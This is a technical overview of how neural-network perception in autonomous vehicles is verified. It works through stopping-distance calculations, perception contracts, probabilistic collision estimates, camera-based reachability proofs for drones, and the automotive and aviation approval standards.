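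A related method samples altered versions of one photograph instead of new photographs. In *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026) apply it to full-size detectors, including the step that removes duplicate boxes. They note that even basic bound propagation may need more than 5,000 gigabytes of memory for such detectors. Their result has the form "with 95% confidence, the detector still finds this object in at least 99% of random small changes to the image".

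By their formula, the first stage of the method needs 1,661 samples for those two percentages. Running the whole detector on 299 random changes and finding no miss would support the same statement, but the method also gives a range for the network's raw outputs, which a solver can search for failures. Either way, the result covers one photograph and one kind of random noise, so it is a statistical version of local robustness and does not predict how the detector will perform on another street.

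### What a proof and a statistical limit each leave uncovered

Suppose one obstacle in 100,000 is a chain. A random test set of 3,000 obstacle images has only about a 3% chance of containing one. Missing every chain would add only 0.001 percentage points to a detector's overall miss rate, so the limit of 0.1% can be correct even if the detector never detects a chain. If the simulator includes chains, a proof covers them in every position and light that the simulator can draw.

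| Situation | Proof over simulated scenes | Limit from n real images |
|---|---|---|
| Rare combination of known things | Covered if the simulator can draw it | Probably absent from the sample |
| Ordinary blur, glare and noise | Covered only within ε | Covered, as often as it occurs |
| New city, season or camera | Needs new scenes and a new ε | Needs new images |
| Rare obstacle nobody listed | Not covered | Hardly affects the result |
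| Retrained detector | Needs more computation | Needs fresh images if the old ones guided the training |

A developer can use real images for the everyday effects that renderers get wrong, and proofs for dangerous combinations too rare to collect. Neither covers a rare obstacle that nobody listed. Collision reports are one way to find such obstacles. Once engineers know about chains, for example, they can add them to the simulator and photograph a few thousand real ones. Those photographs support a separate limit on how often the network misses a chain, which does not depend on how rarely cars encounter one.

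## If the property holds, will the vehicle avoid the obstacle?

An alarm prevents a collision only if the vehicle still has room to stop. Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h), starts to brake half a second after the alarm, and decelerates at 6 m/s². It covers 10 metres before braking and 20²/(2 · 6) ≈ 33 metres while braking, about 43 metres in all. The presence property therefore has to cover obstacles in the car's path up to at least that distance.

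### From metres to pixels

Suppose the camera sits 1.5 metres above a flat road and looks straight ahead. Its focal length is 1,000 pixels, which means that an object one metre tall appears 1,000/D pixels tall at a distance of D metres. The ground at 43.3 metres then lies

1,000 · 1.5 / 43.3 ≈ 35

rows below the horizon, and a box 0.3 metres high at that distance is about 7 pixels tall. The danger zone is the strip of road from this row down to the bottom of the image.

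Whether an obstacle is in the zone depends on where it touches the road, not on which pixels it covers. A box at the far edge of the zone fills the rows from about 28 to 35 below the horizon, so all of it appears above that edge in the image. The head of a 1.8-metre-tall person at the same spot is 7 rows above the horizon.

The zone also depends on speed and grip:

| Speed | Braking | Stopping distance | Rows below the horizon | Height of the box |
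|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 6 m/s² | 13 m | 113 | 23 pixels |
| 20 m/s | 6 m/s² | 43 m | 35 | 7 pixels |
| 20 m/s | 3 m/s² | 77 m | 20 | 4 pixels |
| 30 m/s | 6 m/s² | 90 m | 17 | 3 pixels |

A guaranteed detection distance therefore sets a speed limit. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* requires the stopping distance to be no more than the guaranteed detection distance minus the distance the vehicle covers while the computer processes the data. The lidar theorem of Bansal and colleagues covers obstacles half a metre tall up to 75 metres away. With the half-second delay and braking at 6 m/s², that allows about 27 m/s. The car has to respect this limit even on a road that looks empty, because an obstacle could be just out of range.

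Cautious assumptions about the delay lengthen the stopping distance further. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023) applies Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for safe distances, to a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h with a one-second delay and braking at 5 m/s². The rules allow for the vehicle accelerating during the delay, here at 2 m/s², so it needs about 40 metres to stop, compared with 33 metres if its speed stayed constant during the delay.

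### Slopes, curves and people who walk

If the road starts to rise by 2% in front of the car, the ground 43 metres ahead is 0.87 metres higher and appears only 15 rows below the horizon. A zone that starts at row 35 then reaches 27 metres ahead, which is too short. If the road falls by 2%, the same zone reaches about 100 metres ahead and requires alarms for obstacles that are no danger yet. Driving downhill also lengthens the braking distance. On a 5% slope, gravity reduces the car's deceleration by about 0.5 m/s², so the car needs 46 metres to stop.

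Hard braking dips the nose of the car. If the camera tilts down by one degree, the picture shifts up by about 17 rows, and the flat-road formula gives a distance of 87 metres for an obstacle that is 43 metres away.

On a curve with a radius of 200 metres, the middle of the lane 43 metres ahead is 4.7 metres to the side, or 109 pixels from the centre of the image. A path 2 metres wide is 46 pixels wide at that distance, so a zone drawn for a straight road misses the path completely.

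The zone has to be wider if obstacles can move. The car takes 3.8 seconds to stop, and a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s covers almost 6 metres in that time. To cover everyone who could step in front of the car, the zone has to extend about 130 pixels further on each side at its far edge. It then includes many people on the pavement who will never enter the road. *Mitigating Vulnerable Road Users Occlusion Risk Via Collective Perception* (2024) allows for movement in a similar way, with a circle around each pedestrian or cyclist whose radius is their speed times a chosen period. It also assumes a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and gentle braking at 3.2 m/s². With full grip, those values raise the stopping distance at 20 m/s to 92.5 metres.

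Engineers can make the zone large enough for the worst case, but this causes many needless alarms. They can instead recompute the zone continuously from the car's speed, its tilt and a map of the road. This is more practical, but the guarantee then also depends on those inputs being right.

### Ten images instead of one

The presence property covers single images, but a car receives a stream of them. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) counts how many distance estimates arrive between the point where the car should brake and the last point where it can. If these points are r metres apart, the camera delivers f images a second and the car moves at speed v, the number is r · f / v, rounded down. Suppose the car should brake at 50 metres and has to brake by 43.3. At 20 m/s and 30 images a second, the detector has ten chances to estimate the distance to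 the obstacle within those 6.7 metres.

If the presence property holds for all ten images, the first is enough to raise the alarm. Without a proof, the benefit of having ten images depends on how strongly the errors are correlated. If the detector has an independent 10% chance of missing the obstacle in each image, it misses all ten only once in ten billion cases. But if it misses a white truck because the sky behind it is bright, it will probably miss the truck in the next nine images too.

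One alarm is also not enough if the car releases the brakes when the alarm stops. For this reason, *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) requires the detector to reach a stable confidence before the stopping distance, and treats a large drop in confidence afterwards as a safety failure. The property therefore has to cover obstacles at every distance down to the point where the car stops, but it can't at very short range because the obstacle leaves the picture. A camera with 500 pixel rows below the horizon can no longer see the 0.3-metre box once it is 2.4 metres away.

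Most vehicles therefore have a tracker, a program that remembers detected objects when the detector briefly misses them. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) calculated how many misses such a system can tolerate. In their example, a car travelling at 11.1 m/s brakes for a stopped vehicle, using a lidar detector that processes ten frames a second. In the worst case, the car crashes if braking is interrupted for 0.48 seconds, or five frames. The tracker drops an object only after nine consecutive misses, so a crash requires at least 14 missed frames out of at most 55.

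The detector missed the vehicle ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary test frames and 4.5% of 67 crowded ones. To allow for chance, Salay and colleagues raised these rates to upper limits of 6.7% and 11%, and calculated that 14 or more misses happen in at most about one in 10,000 approaches. Almost 90% of that risk comes from the crowded scenes. The detector did slightly better in those scenes, but their upper limit is higher because so few frames were tested.

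The calculation assumes one such approach every 500 metres, so at 40 km/h a one-in-10,000 chance per approach would allow a crash every 125 hours. This is an upper limit on the crash rate, since the calculation counts every approach with 14 misses as a crash.

The calculated limit isn't a safe upper limit because it is calculated as if misses were independent. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that a detector may miss an unusual car in every frame. If one stopped car in 1,000 is missed in every frame, the risk is at least ten times the calculated limit. A proof of the presence property doesn't require misses to be independent, because it rules them out on all the images it covers.

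### The controller, and braking for nothing

The alarm goes to a controller, which may respond badly. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) examines a learned controller that follows another car on a simulated highway. The controller crashed in situations where braking would have prevented it. Sampling found 3,593 crashes when the car in front made an emergency stop. The training simulator had rarely included such stops, so the controller had not learned to allow for them.

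False alarms are also dangerous because they can cause rear-end collisions. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s brakes fully because of a false alarm, and another car with the same speed and brakes is 20 metres behind. If the second driver reacts after 1.5 seconds, that car needs 63 metres to stop. It has only 53, the 20-metre gap plus the 33 metres the first car travels while braking, so it hits the first car. At 30 images a second, one false alarm in 100,000 images means about one needless stop every hour.

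The controller can wait for three alarms in a row, which filters out isolated errors and adds only 1.3 metres of travel at 20 m/s. But the count then restarts if the network misses the obstacle in a single image. The absence property would make the wait unnecessary for the images it covers.

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) note in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that an input-output property cannot by itself establish that a vehicle is safe, because it leaves out how the vehicle moves in response. They first prove from the equations of motion that a car never hits the one in front if its acceleration always stays within limits that depend on the current distance and relative speed. The property they then check with a verifier is that the network's output always respects these limits. If it does, the car is safe for a drive of any length.

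A car that always brakes at full force satisfies these limits, so this proof too needs a separate check that the car is useful. The proof also assumes that the network receives the true distance and speed, as in ACAS Xu.

### Perception contracts

A perception contract closes this gap with a stated limit on how far the perceived state may differ from the true one. Suppose the car at 20 m/s brakes whenever its estimated distance to an obstacle is at most 50 metres. It moves 0.67 metres between images, so the last image that can trigger braking in time arrives when the true distance is between 43.3 and 44 metres. The car stops in time if perception satisfies this contract:

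if the true distance is at most 44 metres, the estimated distance is at most 50 metres.

An overestimate of 6 metres at the critical moment is therefore harmless. When the obstacle is more than 44 metres away, any estimate is safe, though one that is far too low causes needless braking. At 10 m/s, the car only has to start braking about 14 metres from the obstacle, so an overestimate of 36 metres is harmless under the same rule. A general requirement such as "accurate to within one metre" would be much stricter than necessary for safety.

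Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) generate such contracts automatically in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*. They start from an invariant, a condition that stays true at every step and keeps the vehicle safe when perception is perfect. For a car in a lane, the invariant is roughly that the car keeps moving closer to the centre and lining up better with the road. They then collect pairs of true and estimated positions. A learning program proposes a formula that includes all the harmless pairs, and a solver searches for a pair that satisfies the formula but breaks the invariant. Each pair it finds goes back to the learning program, and the process repeats until the solver finds no more.

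They tried this on an electric vehicle with a lane-detection network, using 24,144 simulated images. Near the centre of the lane, even a tiny error can steer the car slightly the wrong way, so they relaxed the invariant there. They divided the possible positions and headings into 40 regions. In 30 of them, every training image was harmless. The table in their paper shows that they found contracts for 26 to 30 of these regions, depending on the settings. (The text claims all 30 for one setting where the table has 26, and another table in the paper supports the lower number.)

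In the other ten regions, some images led to unsafe steering, mostly when the car was near the edge of the lane and facing outwards. A contract for such a region describes which errors would be acceptable, but the network makes others. Some of the contracts also lack a complete proof. Astorga and colleagues acknowledge that they accepted a contract when the solver returned only false counterexamples, caused by rounding or approximation.

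The main limitation, which applies to all perception contracts, is that a verifier cannot check whether the network meets the contract. The contract is about the true distance, which no formula can compute from a photograph. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues stress in their survey *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (2025) that these contracts "are not input-output contracts" for the network. Astorga and colleagues instead tested the contract on 800 further simulated drives, and *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) also relies on data for this check.

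A verifier can check a contract on simulated images, where the scene description gives the true distance, but the simulation-to-reality gap remains.

Local robustness is a poor substitute for a contract. In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) trained a network to find the centre of a toy road for a small robot car. They could guarantee only that, if each brightness value changed by at most 0.001, the network would place the centre between columns 9 and 107 of an image 112 pixels wide. Several other verifiers could not process the network.

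Contracts can also show where a system should not operate. Mitra and colleagues describe a method that starts with a wide range of conditions and narrows it until a contract fits the data and guarantees safety. Researchers used it to find acceptable lighting and sun angles for automatic landing.

### Working backwards from safety

Another method leaves out the network and calculates what the rest of the system needs from it. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, applied it to an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a taxiway. They first let perception return any estimate at any moment, however wrong. A program then removes the sequences of estimates that could lead the aircraft off the taxiway. The remaining sequences form the weakest sufficient assumption, because they include every sequence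 that keeps the aircraft safe.

Suppose the car with ten images in its buffer has a controller that brakes after two consecutive alarms and keeps braking. The weakest assumption needed is then that the ten results include two consecutive alarms. Counting correct images would rank a detector that is right in every other image above one that is right in only two adjacent images, even though only the second makes the car stop.

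This assumption also works as a monitor while the vehicle is driving, if it uses only the estimates. A perception contract usually can't, because checking it requires the true distance.

### From detection rates to collision rates

Verification with a perception contract gives a yes-or-no result. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) points out that this result does not measure the risk when perception breaks the contract. Real detectors do break such contracts, so several groups calculate a probability of collision instead.

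*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) calculates the chance of a collision during emergency braking. It divides the distance to the obstacle into bins and measures how often the detector finds the obstacle in each. A program called a probabilistic model checker then calculates the chance of a collision from these rates and the car's motion.

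The measured rates need to be corrected for the limited number of test images and for variation in the detection rate within each distance bin. In one of Cleaveland and colleagues' experiments, the detection rate at a distance of D metres is 1/(1 + e^(0.1(D − 35))), or 62% at 30 metres and 38% at 40 metres. Using the average of about 50% for the whole bin would overstate the chance of detecting the obstacle early, when the car still has the most room. The researchers therefore give each bin a range of rates, and the model checker returns a range of collision probabilities.

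They then tested the method with the object detector YOLO11 in a driving simulator. They measured detection rates on 181,000 images and compared the predictions with 500 braking runs. The car started at 20 m/s, 50 metres from a stationary car, and the safety rule required it to stay more than 5 metres away. It crashed in 330 of the 500 runs. The predicted range contained the observed crash rate for every bin width they tried, while the range from an earlier method that used the measured rates without corrections never contained it.

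The 66% crash rate is due to the controller as well as the detector. The controller has no memory, so it stops braking whenever the detector misses the obstacle in an image. A tracker would presumably have prevented many of the crashes.

The data also came from one model of car, a red Toyota Prius, which limits how far the prediction generalizes. Mitra and colleagues note that many methods in this field treat each image separately, so they share the weakness of the 14-frame calculation.

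This approach has several variations. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses test data to bound the perception error in each part of the vehicle's range, then computes every state the vehicle could reach with errors within those bounds. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) also checks whether the model still fits the place where the vehicle will operate.

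### Every path through a 3D scene

A proof can also include the camera and follow the vehicle image by image. *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* (Habeeb, Deka and colleagues, 2023) does this for a small drone that follows a road. A neural network takes a 49-by-49-pixel image and chooses left, straight or right. The scene consists of coloured triangles, and the drone must cross a certain line without touching any of them.

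If the camera moves by a tiny amount, every corner of every triangle may still fall in the same pixel, which leaves the image unchanged. The tool, AirVerif, uses this to divide the possible starting positions into regions within which every position produces the same image, and runs the network once for each region. It then moves each region in the chosen direction, checks whether it hits a triangle on the way, and divides it again. Because the tool only has to run the network, the network's size hardly matters.

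The number of regions grows quickly with the number of triangles. A follow-up paper, *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* (Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues, 2024), replaces the exact images with a lower and an upper limit for each pixel. Its tool, CamVerif, passes these limits to the verifier α,β-CROWN to find which directions the network might output. If a possible path hits something, the tool divides the region further to check whether the collision can really happen.

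These are some of the scenes that CamVerif proved safe:

| Scene | Edges of triangles | Length of path | AirVerif | CamVerif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple road | 36 | 10.5 m | 3 min | 3 min |
| Road with more objects | 636 | 10.5 m | 28 min | 4.8 h |
| Buildings | 5,187 | 6.5 m | no result | 48 min |
| Pine trees | 11,091 | 6.5 m | no result | 64 min |
| Warehouse | 50,376 | 10.5 m | no result | 36 h |
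| London streets | 95,850 | 10.5 m | no result | 76 h |

CamVerif settled 28 cases, proving 21 safe and finding a collision in seven. AirVerif settled 15 of those 28. In five other cases, which had longer paths, CamVerif reached no verdict in 20 hours.

Unlike a proof about one image, these results cover the whole chain from camera to movement, including every image on the way. But each covers only a very small region of starting positions, usually a one-centimetre cube. In one scene, the drone was safe from every point in such a cube, but a three-centimetre cube contained a starting point that led to a collision. The camera always points in the same direction, and nothing in the scene moves.

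The proofs for the largest scenes are less impressive than their run times make them seem. In another London scene, with 68,400 edges, the pixel limits were so loose that CamVerif could not rule out any direction at any of 403 positions. It still proved the scene safe, because no combination of left, straight and right hit anything. The proof took 82 hours and would have succeeded with any network, even one that ignored the camera. In the simple road scene, by contrast, the tool ruled out two of the three directions at every position, so the result depended on what the network did.

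*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* addresses a related difficulty for trained image generators. Halving the widest range of positions may barely change the controller's action, so the method bases each split on its effect on that action.

### What approval guidance asks for

Road-vehicle safety standards start from hazards to people rather than from the network. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults, such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers a detector that works as designed but misses an obstacle such as a chain. Under ISO 21448, developers look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, set criteria for acceptable risk, and provide evidence for both known and unknown scenarios. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this to AI components. Under it, developers derive safety requirements from the vehicle's behaviour,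 use suitable data, carry out testing, and present an argument that connects the evidence to the requirements.

None of these documents sets a maximum miss rate for pedestrian detectors or requires a proof about a neural network. ISO 26262 recommends formal verification for software at its two highest risk levels, but that recommendation was written with conventional code in mind. A developer could include a proof of the presence property in the safety argument, alongside tests and road data. The calculation by Salay and colleagues shows where the proof would fit, because they designed their method to link a crash limit for the whole vehicle to measurable requirements for the detector.

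Aviation has more experience with proofs. Since 2011, DO-333, a supplement to the main standard for aircraft software, has let developers replace some tests with formal proofs. In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its machine learning guidance, which covers systems that assist people or work together with them. Applicants have to define the operating conditions, show that their data represent those conditions, estimate performance on new data, and check that the trained model is stable and robust.

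Formal methods are one possible way to meet the last of these requirements, a use EASA studied with Collins Aerospace in 2023. A proof of local robustness suits this requirement well. A proof of the presence property would support a stronger claim, but the applicant would still need other evidence that the input region contains the images the aircraft's camera will record.
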